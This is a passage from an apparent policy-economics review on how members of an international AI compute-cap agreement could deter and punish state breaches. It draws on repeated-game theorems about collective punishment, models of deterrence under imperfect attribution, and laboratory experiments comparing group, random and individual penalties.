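Their third theorem covers collective punishment, meaning every equilibrium in which the players' future payoffs all move along a single line, so that when one player's payoff falls, everyone else's changes in fixed proportion. Price wars between identical firms fit this definition, as does suspending a treaty for all its members. The definition also includes a group split into two fixed camps, one of which gains whatever the other loses.

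In all such equilibria, cooperation fails unless the players' horizon, 1/(1 − δ), is exponentially large in N. Better monitoring does not relax this requirement, and C does not appear in the theorem. Even if everyone could see every individual outcome, the best collective scheme would reduce that information to a single yes or no, because its only decision is whether to suspend the agreement for all. Under such a scheme, knowing who was responsible does not help the members.

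The best scheme of this kind is a tail test, in which the players count the good outcomes and punish everyone if there are too few. If they set the threshold near the expected number, one player's act changes the result fairly often, but the group fails the test about half the time even when everyone complies. If they set it much lower, the group rarely fails, but one player's act hardly ever changes the result, so only an enormous penalty will deter her.

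Sugaya and Wolitzky express this dilemma in two inequalities. For large N, the number of good outcomes roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = √(π(1 − π)N). Let z be the threshold, measured in standard deviations from the expected number, f(z) the height of the standard bell curve at that point and F(z) the area to its left. Let τ be the penalty. Then

f(z)τ/σ ≥ g and F(z)τ ≤ R.

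In the first inequality, f(z)/σ is the chance that one player's act decides the test. That chance times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from breach. The second inequality keeps the average penalty within the range of payoffs available in a period. The penalty itself cannot exceed R/(1 − δ), the loss of the whole range in every period for ever.

Dividing one inequality by the other gives f(z)/F(z) ≥ gσ/R. For thresholds far below the expected number, the left side is roughly the distance |z|, while the right side grows with the square root of N. The threshold must therefore move further into the tail as the group grows. Because the height of a bell curve falls exponentially with the square of |z|, the penalty must grow exponentially to compensate, which is possible only with an exponentially long horizon.

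The figures below assume 10% noise and a gain from breach of half the payoff range. They are approximations calculated for this comparison, not Sugaya and Wolitzky's own numbers. One column uses the two inequalities above. The other uses exact binomial probabilities and includes two details from the paper's full proof: a breach changes a player's outcome only 80% of the time, and a penalty starts only in the next period.

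| Players | Minimum δ, two inequalities | Minimum δ, exact counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.915 |
| 1,000 | horizon of about 357,000 periods | horizon of about 25 million periods |

The bell curve is inaccurate for ten players, so the exact figure of 0.62 is better. For 1,000 players, both methods give absurd answers. If each period were a month, even the shorter horizon would be almost 30,000 years. These are also the most lenient values possible. At the minimum for 100 or 1,000 players, the average penalty uses up the entire payoff range, so the agreement would deter breaches but be worth nothing to its members.

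Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, found another reason why identifying violators may not be enough. They add a small chance that any given player is committed to defecting whatever happens. Even if everyone sees every action, a large group can then sustain cooperation only if it can push defectors' payoffs below the population average. Otherwise a rational player does better by imitating the committed defectors, since one more defector hardly changes how the others behave. In their public-goods example, voluntary payments to contributors fail even though players can direct the money to exactly those who contributed, whereas compulsory fines on non-contributors can work. A state that exceeded a compute cap while still benefiting from the safety created by others' restraint would resemble the non-contributor, and withholding rewards from it might not be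 enough.

### What this means for a handful of states

No plausible AI agreement would have 1,000 members, and few states could train a frontier model. With ten members, the theorem about collective punishment matters little, because a δ of 0.62 is not a demanding requirement. Ten governments could well deter each other by threatening to abandon the agreement together, though how much they would lose by relying on that threat is a separate question.

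Suppose the ten states observe only how many of them had bad outcomes, and end the agreement for all, if necessary by lottery, when there are too many. With 10% noise and g = 0.5, the loss formula gives:

| Bad outcomes that trigger punishment | Chance of this if all comply | Minimum δ | Loss per state and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 3 or more | 0.070 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
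| 4 or more | 0.013 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 5 or more | 0.0016 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Under collective punishment, ten states with a discount factor δ of 0.94 would lose 18% of the agreement's value to punishments even though none of them had chosen to breach it. Five states with about the same patience would lose 11%. Targeted punishment based on the same individual outcomes would reduce the loss to 6.25% for either group and would work at δ = 0.4. The ten states could match that loss with collective punishment if they punished only when all ten outcomes were bad, but they would need a horizon of about 670 million periods.

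For a small group, then, the main objection to collective punishment is that it harms states that comply, and this harm is already large with five members. The comparison still assumes that the group can punish one state without hurting the rest.

Governments would not know each other's exact δ, but that is a lesser difficulty. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) discusses a game with only two signals, in which the players cannot attribute a deviation to anyone. Cooperation in that game may be limited, but the players need only know that they are all more patient than some threshold to sustain whatever cooperation is possible.

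### Do the assumptions fit an AI agreement?

In these theorems, the difficulty with large groups comes entirely from noise that is independent across players. Errors in a joint estimate of compute may not be independent. Suppose a breach adds 80 units to the total, and the members set their threshold so that false alarms occur 5% of the time. If each state's figure has an independent error of typically 10 units, the error in the total is about 32 units for ten states and 100 for a hundred. Going from ten states to a hundred then lowers the chance of catching a lone breach from 81% to 20% and raises the loss per state from 0.03 to 0.17. If the whole error came instead from one mistaken assumption about chip production, it need not grow with membership, and a hundred states could do as well as ten.

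Sugaya and Wolitzky's first theorem still holds, with KC in place of C, if noise is independent only between groups of K players. If a single source of noise affects everyone, K equals N and the bound no longer depends on the number of players. They leave open whether some version of their results would hold under a milder departure from independence.

Real data on AI chips contain linked errors, because smuggled chips make one country's holdings look too large and another's too small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total.

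The theorems also assume that payoffs stay within fixed limits as the group grows. Whether collective punishment can deter depends on the gain from breach as a share of the payoff range, multiplied by the square root of N. If the gain were 5% of the range, the two inequalities would be no harder to satisfy with 1,000 players than with ten players and a gain of 50%. A government that expected an unrestrained AI race to end in catastrophe would see the range as vast compared with anything it could gain by cheating. Collective punishment would then deter even in a large group, though an error in the noisy count could set off the catastrophe.

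The gain from a breach could also rise with the number of states. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, a market grows with the number of firms, so a firm that undercuts all its rivals gains more when it has more of them. Their result on random auditing does not hold in that case. Similarly, a state that alone broke an AI limit might gain more by getting ahead of fifty rivals than by getting ahead of five.

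The worked examples treat all players as identical, but the general theorems do not require this. The theorems limit only the average gain that players forgo, so a few players can still forgo a lot. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller, who is tempted to supply poor quality, and any number of buyers, who are not tempted to do anything wrong. Watching the seller is enough, and with 10% noise, a δ of 0.59 sustains good quality however many buyers there are.

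AI capacity is concentrated enough for this to matter. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. In an agreement with fifty members, perhaps two or three could exceed the cap by a dangerous margin, and the others would be more like the buyers. The relevant N is the number of states able to commit a serious breach. While N stays small, members can monitor each of those states separately, additional members add little to the cost, and these theorems give no reason to limit membership. If cheaper training put dangerous systems within reach of many more states, N would rise and the case for relying on collective punishment would weaken.

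## Theory: when better detection helps deterrence and when it needs better attribution

A state considering breaking a compute cap can roughly estimate the penalty it risks. Suppose monitors detect a breach with probability d and, if they do, identify the right state with probability a. The members then impose a penalty F on that state. The expected penalty is d·a·F, and the state complies if this is at least as large as its gain from the breach, g.

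Detection (d) and attribution (a) affect this product in the same way. With d = 0.5, a = 0.4 and F = 2, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is too small to deter a gain of 0.5. Raising either d or a by a quarter, to 0.625 or 0.5 respectively, brings the penalty to 0.5. For the same increase in percentage points, improving whichever is lower raises the penalty more. Here, ten more points of attribution add 0.1, while ten more points of detection add 0.08.

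In Gan's two-country game, a is always 1 because each country knows that any finding concerns the other. A successful secret advance is worth 0.7 more to a country than cooperation, and being caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than succeeding. A detection rate of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is therefore enough to deter. If there were more countries and a penalty of the same size had to reach the right one, the required rate would be 32% divided by a. If half of all findings named the right country, that rate would be 64%. If fewer than 32% did, even perfect detection would not deter.

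Technical work on AI limits addresses d more than a or F. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave open what response would follow or what would make it a deterrent. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and attribution as separate challenges that remain once specific verification mechanisms are in place.

The simple product leaves out penalties that fall on innocent states. It also assumes the members will punish whichever state the evidence points to, however weak the evidence.

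### Penalties on the innocent

Only the extra risk of punishment that a breach brings deters a state. If false alarms expose it to punishment with probability f when nobody has breached, its incentive to comply is (d·a − f)F. With f = 0.05, the incentive in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Making the alarm more sensitive can reduce the incentive further. If a lower threshold raises d from 0.5 to 0.7 but also raises f from 0.05 to 0.15, the incentive falls to 0.26, even though the monitors catch 40% more breaches.

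Misidentification has a different effect. Lando's *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004) gives the example of police who misread a licence plate and fine the wrong driver for speeding. This can happen to a driver whether or not he speeds, so it gives him no reason to speed. Similarly, suppose state A is blamed for B's breach with probability q, whatever A does. A then expects to lose (d·a + q)F if it breaches and qF if it complies, so q does not affect its choice.

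Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the guilty one goes free. In their example, a criminal has a 50% chance of paying a $50 fine, which deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If mistakes of identity cut the chance of convicting the criminal to 40%, the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20. The two arguments are compatible because Lando holds the chance of convicting the guilty fixed, while Garoupa and Rizzolli let it fall. In d·a·F, a lower value of a already reflects that fall, so subtracting a further amount for misidentification would count the same loss twice.

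Lando expects any remaining effects on deterrence to be small, mainly because many people share the risk of wrongful conviction. But an AI agreement would have few members, so each would bear more of that risk, and some penalties can be imposed only once. If a state has a 20% chance of being expelled for another state's breach, the threat of expulsion for its own breach is a fifth weaker. Frequent mistakes could also make public condemnation a weaker penalty. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that criminal records mean less when courts often convict the innocent.

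Monitors can also check more than deterrence requires. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses audits of applicants who may cheat to qualify. Once audits are frequent enough to deter cheating, additional ones only flag honest applicants by mistake, and with enough of them, qualified people stop applying. Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be compliant states leaving the agreement.

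### A punisher that may be wrong

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a cyberattack victim that wants to punish the guilty party but fears punishing an innocent one. They use "attribution" to mean working out both whether an attack happened and who did it, and they call the second task "identification".

The model has n potential attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one randomly chosen attacker gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

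An attacker loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. Each attacker privately knows what it would gain from an attack. The defender gains y if it retaliates against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y if it retaliates against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. For example, a defender with y = 0.25 must be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

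The defender calculates the probability that attacker i is guilty using Bayes' rule:

βᵢ = γpᵢπᵢ / [nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)].

Here pᵢ is the probability that attacker i attacks when it has the opportunity, πᵢ is the probability of the observed signal if i attacks, and π₀ is the probability of the same signal if nobody does. The numerator measures how well an attack by i explains the signal. The denominator adds up all possible explanations, including a false alarm.

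If the signal is anonymous and never a false alarm, the formula reduces to pᵢ/Σⱼpⱼ, which is attacker i's share of all expected attacks. Suppose A, B and C each attack at 20% of their opportunities. After an attack, each is guilty with probability one third. If A's rate rises to 60%, the probability that A is guilty rises to 60%, and the probabilities for B and C fall to 20% each. A's increase therefore makes B and C less likely to face retaliation and gives them more reason to attack.

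The model's central mechanism is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspect and attack more, which in turn draws some suspicion away from the first. Baliga and colleagues give a real example of an attacker hiding behind a more suspect party. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

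The process does not spiral endlessly, because suspicion depends on relative rates of attack. If all the attackers doubled their rates, each would be at least as suspect as before, since a false alarm would become a less likely explanation. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

In this model, an attacker cares only about how much an attack raises its own risk of retaliation. The risk of being blamed for someone else's attack cancels out, as Lando argued. Misidentification still weakens deterrence because it leaves the defender too unsure to act.

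With a fully anonymous signal, better detection may then be worthless. Suppose there are ten attackers, all of which would gain from an unpunished attack, and a defender that must be more than 50% sure who is guilty before it retaliates. If all ten attack whenever they can, the probability that any particular attacker is guilty never exceeds 10%. The defender therefore never retaliates, so all ten do attack whenever they can. Raising detection from 50% to 90% changes nothing, although under the formula d·a·F the expected penalty would almost double.

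### Four improvements that never increase attacks

In the model, detecting attacks that the defender used to miss always helps if the new evidence never leads the defender to retaliate against anyone but the attacker. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts and bad engineering. If the worm had contained a feature unique to American attacks, Iran would have gained from learning to detect that feature. The United States would have had more reason to hold back, and other countries' attacks would have been less likely to be blamed on it.

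Replacing misidentification with non-detection also helps deterrence. Suppose some of A's attacks produce evidence too weak to justify retaliating against A, but their existence makes it harder to tell whether B committed similar attacks. The defender does better if it doesn't detect those attacks by A at all. It wasn't going to punish A for them anyway, and when the same kind of evidence does appear, it points more clearly to B.

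Fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence because the defender has more confidence in each alarm and because attacking adds more to the attacker's risk of retaliation.

The fourth improvement is better detection that is independent of identification, meaning that the newly detected attacks leave the same mix of clues as those the defender already detected. The defender's beliefs then depend only on the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so doubling detection makes an alarm as convincing as halving false alarms would. This improvement never increases attacks, but it may not reduce them, as the example with ten attackers shows.

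### Detecting more attacks and deterring fewer

Better detection can backfire when the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. In each round, Israel, Saudi Arabia or neither has an opportunity to attack, each with a one-third chance. Iran retaliates against a country only if it is more than 75% sure that country attacked.

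There are no false alarms. Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the other two thirds produce signal 1. It also misses a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks, but another third produce signal 1 and the rest produce signal 2. Signal 1 is therefore evidence that Israel attacked, but not proof, and signal 2 occurs only when Saudi Arabia attacked.

Israel's gain from an attack is 1 with probability 4/5 and 1/2 otherwise. Saudi Arabia's is 1 or 1/4 with equal probability. At first, Iran retaliates against Israel after signal 1 and against Saudi Arabia after signal 2. An Israeli attack then brings retaliation on Israel with probability 2/3, which deters Israel when its gain is only 1/2. A Saudi attack brings retaliation on Saudi Arabia with probability 1/3, which deters Saudi Arabia when its gain is only 1/4. Israel therefore attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2 of its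 opportunities.

Iran then learns to detect the third of Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these now produce signal 2. The table traces the effects one at a time:

| | Israel attacks | Saudi Arabia attacks | Chance that signal 1 means Israel | Chance that signal 2 means Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 4/5 | 1/2 | 76% | 100% |
| Better detection, same attack rates | 4/5 | 1/2 | 76% | 38% |
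| Saudi Arabia no longer deterred | 4/5 | 1 | 62% | 56% |
| Israel no longer deterred | 1 | 1 | 67% | 50% |

Signal 2 becomes too ambiguous for Iran to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because Saudi attacks are now more common, signal 1 is no longer clear enough evidence against Israel for Iran to act on it either. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. Iran now detects every Israeli attack and still detects two thirds of Saudi attacks, but the chance of an attack in any round has risen from 43% to 67%.

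The damage arises partly because Iran's initial 76% is barely above its 75% threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the same improvement would still free Saudi Arabia to attack, but signal 1 would remain strong enough to hold Israel to its original rate. The damage also depends on which signal the newly detected attacks produce. If they had produced signal 1, Israel would have faced retaliation after every attack instead of two in three.

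### When a sharper test weakens ordinary evidence

Baliga and colleagues' second example has only one attacker, so the defender is unsure only about whether an attack took place. An ordinary warning appears after three quarters of attacks and in one quarter of periods without an attack. The attacker gains 1/3 from an attack, and the defender retaliates if it is more than 50% sure that an attack took place.

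In equilibrium, the attacker attacks just often enough that a warning leaves the defender 50% sure that an attack occurred. If it attacked more often, the defender would always retaliate and attacking would not be worthwhile. If it attacked less often, the defender would never retaliate and the attacker could attack freely. A warning is three times as likely after an attack as without one, so the equilibrium attack rate is 1/4.

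Investigators then discover a snippet of code that only this attacker uses. They find it in a quarter of attacks and never by mistake. The defender detects no more attacks than before but now has conclusive proof of some. Warnings without the snippet follow only half of attacks, so they are now twice as likely after an attack as without one, down from three times as likely. The equilibrium attack rate rises to 1/3.

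In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga explains the reasoning with the example of the United States and Russia. Once American intelligence improves, weak evidence of a Russian attack looks more like a false alarm, because better intelligence should have found stronger evidence. Retaliating with certainty whenever the snippet turns up does not make up for this, because an attack has only a one-in-four chance of leaving the snippet and the attacker gains 1/3.

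The new test protects the innocent. If the attacker holds back, its risk of retaliation falls from 1/6 to 1/12. But the defender is worse off if an attack harms it more than half as much as mistaken retaliation does, and the model's assumptions imply that it does at these values.

### Committing to a policy in advance

The extra information does harm because the defender decides whether to retaliate only after seeing the evidence. If the defender could commit in advance to treating an ordinary warning just as it did before the discovery, the information could not hurt it. That remedy is not available in the Iranian example because the newly detected Israeli attacks look the same as some Saudi ones, and Iran can't ignore the Israeli attacks without also ignoring those Saudi ones.

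Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker attacks no more often, and possibly less often, if the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. Without that commitment, the defender retaliates too little, because retaliation can't deter an attack that has already happened. The case for more retaliation is strongest when an attack makes the signal much more likely, the attacker is close to indifferent about attacking, and the attack would harm the defender severely.

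The best policy can involve retaliating less after some signals. In a third example, the defender sees either a strong signal or an ambiguous one that is equally likely with and without an attack. Without commitment, it retaliates half the time after each. Under the best commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. This deters the attacker whenever the attacker's potential gain is small. Attacks are then rarer, so the ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm.

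In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise governments to retaliate harder when an attack is clearly attributable and to hold back when it is not. They also advise governments to concentrate on the adversaries they can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Wolitzky told MIT News that reflexively blaming Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

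The available penalties also affect deterrence. In the model, giving the defender a more damaging means of retaliation never increases attacks, but adding a milder one can, because an unsure defender may use it where it would otherwise have chosen the harsher one. This is a problem for fines or small cuts in compute allowances under an AI agreement. They spare the other members, but governments might settle for them when only a heavier penalty would deter. Members could reduce that risk by fixing in advance which penalty follows which finding.

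### From one defender to an AI agreement

Baliga and colleagues' defender makes its own decision, whereas the members of an AI agreement would usually have to decide together. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate against an outside attacker. Suppose each of four members independently votes to punish after 80% of real breaches and 25% of false alarms. The voting rule then makes a large difference:

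| Votes needed | Chance of punishing a real breach | Chance of punishing a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 68% |
| 3 of 4 | 82% | 5% |
| 4 of 4 | 41% | 0.4% |

These figures apply Aambø's formula to invented voting probabilities. If a violator would gain as much from a breach as it would lose from punishment, deterrence requires at least a 50% chance of punishment, and a unanimity rule gives a lower chance than that. In Aambø's simulations of a four-member coalition, a majority rule usually gave the best balance. Aambø assumes that members judge independently, which is unlikely when allies share intelligence. In an AI agreement, the suspect is also a member, so it could veto its own punishment under a unanimity rule.

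Members may also hesitate more than a lone defender would. In the model, the defender receives the whole benefit of correct retaliation, but in an agreement all the members share the benefit of deterrence, while a state that imposes sanctions bears much of their cost. Each member may therefore prefer to let others impose them, and can use a demand for stronger proof as an excuse to wait.

The largest difference from the model is that states in an AI agreement can lose the benefits of future cooperation. Baliga and colleagues model a single round, which is equivalent to a longer interaction in which nobody responds to what happened earlier. This rules out the threat to suspend an agreement for everyone. In the Iranian example, if Iran could commit to punishing both countries after any detected attack, the improvement in detection would raise Israel's risk of retaliation from two thirds to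 certainty. Deterrence would become stronger, but Iran would punish an innocent country after every detected attack.

In this model, anonymous detection therefore weakens deterrence when the members insist on punishing only the guilty. If they rely on collective punishment, better detection helps even when it doesn't identify the violator. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and g = 0.5, raising the chance of detecting a lone breach from 50% to 90% would cut each state's loss from false alarms from about 0.056 to 0.029 per period. Keeping detection at 50% but identifying a suspect, as in the earlier ten-state example, would cut the loss to about 0.006 if only the suspect were punished.

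Suspicion of one party should also embolden the others under AI limits, since the mechanism depends only on Bayes' rule. If most governments expected one member to cheat, the others would run less risk by cheating themselves. The effect could be stronger than in the model, where attackers neither gain nor lose from each other's attacks. Under a compute cap, a state that expects its rivals to breach also has less reason to comply, because it risks falling behind if it does.

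The two harmful effects also require potential violators to know how good the monitoring is. States that negotiate inspections together would know a good deal about them. But if a state improves its national intelligence without violators knowing, the improvement can only benefit that state.

An extension of the model adds deliberate deception by letting one attacker imitate the others. All else being equal, it prefers to imitate those that are more aggressive, easier to detect or easier to identify, because evidence against them is more convincing. If anyone could fake the relevant evidence, a state that opened its data centres to close inspection might therefore become a more attractive state to frame.

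Strong threats are a poor substitute for evidence when a government's attribution is weak. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, model a defender that can make costless claims about its power to retaliate. There is only one attacker, so the defender's uncertainty is about whether an attack occurred. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), explains that such claims can never be fully truthful in equilibrium, because the defender would sometimes gain by misrepresenting its strength. Partly informative claims can reduce attacks, but only in an equilibrium that requires the defender to be fairly good at telling a real attack from a false alarm.

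An AI agreement may also need to catch breaches that it fails to deter. In Gan's example, a 32% detection rate is just enough to deter, but a country that advanced in secret anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would pay for. Detecting a secret program has some value even before other states know whose it is, because they can resume their own development if they learn of it in time.

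## Laboratory experiments on group and individual penalties

The theory assumes that players work out what they would lose from a breach, and that they punish when their strategy requires it. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people do either. Many of the relevant experiments come from environmental economics, because regulators face a similar problem when several farms share a river. They can measure the pollution in the water but not each farm's contribution.

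### Charging every polluter for the full harm

In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a scheme for controlling pollution without identifying who caused it. The regulator sets a target for total pollution and charges every polluter for the full harm done by each unit above the target. In one version, the regulator also pays every polluter at the same rate for each unit below the target.

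Suppose a unit of pollution causes 10 in damage, and each of ten farms can remove its first unit for 4, its second for 8 and its third for 12. Each farm should remove two units, and the regulator sets the target on that basis. A farm that removes only one saves 8, but it raises total pollution by one unit and so loses 10. It is therefore better off removing the second unit, whatever the other nine farms do.

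The other nine farms also lose 10 each, so the regulator collects 100 for harm worth 10. As with Holmstrom's principal, that money has to leave the group. Errors in measuring the river cancel out over time. If the reading is five units too high one year and five too low the next, a compliant farm pays 50 and then gets 50 back. But the payments for low pollution give the farms a reason to collude. If all ten removed their third unit, each would spend 12 and receive 100.

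Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four schemes of this type in the laboratory. Some, like the charge above, had a single equilibrium, while others used an all-or-nothing penalty and had several. In the working-paper version, Spraggon (1998) concluded that such schemes can bring a group's total close to the best level. In a follow-up with players who differed from one another, *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, Spraggon (2003) also found that groups could reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality. Similarly, a group could stay within a total compute cap while some members cut far more than their share and others less.

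Other experiments disagree about which group penalty works best. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) used a game in which the polluters themselves suffered from the pollution. A charge on excess total pollution and an individual tax on each player's inputs were both very efficient and reliable, and a fixed group fine was fairly efficient. When the charge was combined with payments for low pollution, players were worse off than with no regulation at all. Yet *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* (Camacho Cuena and Requate, 2004) found that a charge combined with payments did better than fines, and that players removed only slightly too much pollution. The opportunity for collusion may explain why this combination can fail badly in some groups and not in others.

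### Fining everyone or one player at random

In 1991 Anastasios Xepapadeas proposed that when total pollution is too high, the regulator should fine one polluter chosen at random, guilty or not, and share the money among the rest. Critics replied that this cannot deter polluters who are indifferent to risk, for the reason Holmstrom had given. The scheme can work if the regulator keeps the money, or if polluters dislike risk, as in Rasmusen's "scapegoat" contract, which punishes one random member of a group.

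Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, compared a collective fine with a random one in Costa Rica. Their subjects were 32 managers of coffee mills, which pollute rivers, and 74 students. They played in pairs, and each player chose to remove between zero and three units of pollution. Both games paid players for removing pollution and imposed a fine if the pair removed fewer than four units. The collective fine was split equally between the players. Under the random fine, one player, chosen at random, paid the full fine and also lost the payment for removing pollution, while the other received the whole payment but none of the fine money. The two games had the same expected payoffs.

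If both players removed two units, each earned 74. If one player removed two and the other only one, the player who removed one earned 72 and the other earned 32. If both removed one, each earned 47. Removing the second unit earned a player 2 more if the partner also removed two, but 15 less if the partner stopped at one. Removing two units rather than one therefore raised a player's expected earnings only if the player was more than about 88% sure that the partner would comply. If the experimenters drew that round for payment, the gain of 2 was worth about 17 cents to a manager and less than 2 cents to a student.

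The table shows how often both players removed two units, averaged over five rounds:

| Sample | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, 16 pairs | collective fine, 25% | random fine, 60% |
| Students, 21 pairs | collective fine, 35% | random fine, 47% |
| Students, 16 pairs | random fine, 36% | collective fine, 59% |

Practice seems to have mattered more than the type of fine. The percentages above, which come from the article's round-by-round figures, support this conclusion. The formal test for the games played first can't be used as evidence, because the article's pooled table repeats the first student sample's counts for the second.

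Students who faced the collective fine first missed the target in about half of all rounds. Managers missed it in about a third, and in about 40% of rounds they met it wastefully, mostly by removing more pollution than necessary. Every manager who paid a random fine removed more pollution afterwards. Only about half of the fined students did, and many of those soon went back to removing less. Some participants complained privately that it was unfair to fine a player who had met the target. With only two players, each could also work out what the other had done, even though the regulator could not.

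The benefit of practice may not carry over to other settings. Camacho Cuena and Requate found that experience made players fall even further short of the pollution target. *Schemes to Regulate Non-Point Water Pollution*, a review of several of these experiments, concludes that both collective and random fines leave pollution above the target and perform worse over time.

### Punishing the group when the offender is known

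In *Strike one hundred to educate one* (2021), Chapkovski compared group and individual penalties. In groups of three, 108 Columbia University students played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every player had 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common fund, which returned half a token to each member for every token contributed. A computer checked each group with probability one third. Under individual sanctions, a player who had contributed fewer than 11 tokens lost 7 tokens. Under collective sanctions, all three lost 7 if any of them had contributed fewer than 11.

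Collective sanctions did not increase contributions, which averaged 8.1 tokens under collective sanctions and 8.2 under individual ones. When players could also pay to punish each other, the averages were 10.0 and 11.4. Chapkovski reports this difference as statistically significant, but it comes from only nine groups under one rule and ten under the other. Most participants thought collective sanctions unfair, and players who considered their rule fairer contributed more.

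The fine was too small to deter a selfish player under either rule. Contributing 11 tokens cost a player 5.5, while the expected fine for not doing so was at most 2.3. Collective sanctions weakened the incentive further, because complying saved a player from a fine only if both partners also complied. When players could not punish each other, 51% of contributions under collective sanctions fell below the threshold. If partners' choices were independent, both would have complied only about a quarter of the time, which cuts the expected saving from 2.3 tokens to about 0.6. Yet contributions barely differed between the two rules, which suggests that players gave the fine little thought, or that they felt worse about a breach when others would be fined for it.

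Chapkovski's result is therefore weak evidence about penalties large enough to deter. The computer could also identify the rule-breaker, so fining the innocent was unnecessary. People may find collective punishment easier to accept when nobody can identify the offender.

In an unpublished experiment by Eric Dickson (2007), one randomly chosen member of a group of five could punish the others collectively. According to Chapkovski's summary, collective punishment had a small and brief positive effect when the punisher gained from the group's cooperation, and a negative effect when the punisher's interests opposed the group's. An outside body that kept the fines paid under an AI agreement would have a similar conflict of interest. Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, object that Dickson's study has no comparison group without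 collective punishment, so it cannot show how well such punishment works.

Random punishment did better in *Blind Justice* (2010), by Fatas, Morales and Ubeda. If a group's average contribution was too low, one randomly chosen member was excluded from the common fund. Participants considered this unfair, but they cooperated much more. Chapkovski points out that the chance of exclusion rose with the number of violators, which gave players a selfish reason to comply when they expected more violations.

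### Punishing on unreliable evidence

The defender in Baliga and colleagues' model stops retaliating when it is too unsure who is guilty, but the students in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) kept punishing despite such doubt. In the experiment, 192 participants at the University of Bonn played ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four. After each round, players received a separate report of each other player's contribution. Depending on the version, each report was accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, and otherwise showed a random number. In these three versions, a player could then spend one unit of money to take three from another player. A fourth version had 50% accuracy and no punishment.

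At 50% accuracy, a player who contributed everything had a one-in-four chance of being reported to any given partner as having contributed less than half. The chance that at least one of the three partners received such a report was about 58%. Despite this risk of error, players punished more often, though with smaller fines. Violators received mild penalties and changed their behaviour little, while many cooperators lost money.

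Even at 90% accuracy, the players' total earnings were only about as high as in a game without punishment, and at 50% they were lower. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that when evidence is this poor, it is probably better to require a high standard of proof, even if nobody can be punished as a result. They think the same reasoning supports international law's limits on sanctions and the duties to share information in many treaties.

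The experiment also made it unusually hard to learn from past evidence, because the players' labels changed randomly every round and nobody could link suspicious reports about the same person. States in an AI agreement would keep their identities, so repeated weak evidence against one of them could become convincing. Grechenig and colleagues' results suggest that, until then, hasty punishment might be as much of a danger as the reluctance to punish that Baliga and colleagues predict.

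### Committing to collective punishment in advance

Duell and colleagues studied a case closer to an AI agreement with good detection and poor attribution. Groups of four played 50 rounds, and in each round every player either contributed 20 tokens or kept them. Players always learned the exact total, but the reports each received about individual members were right only 60% of the time.

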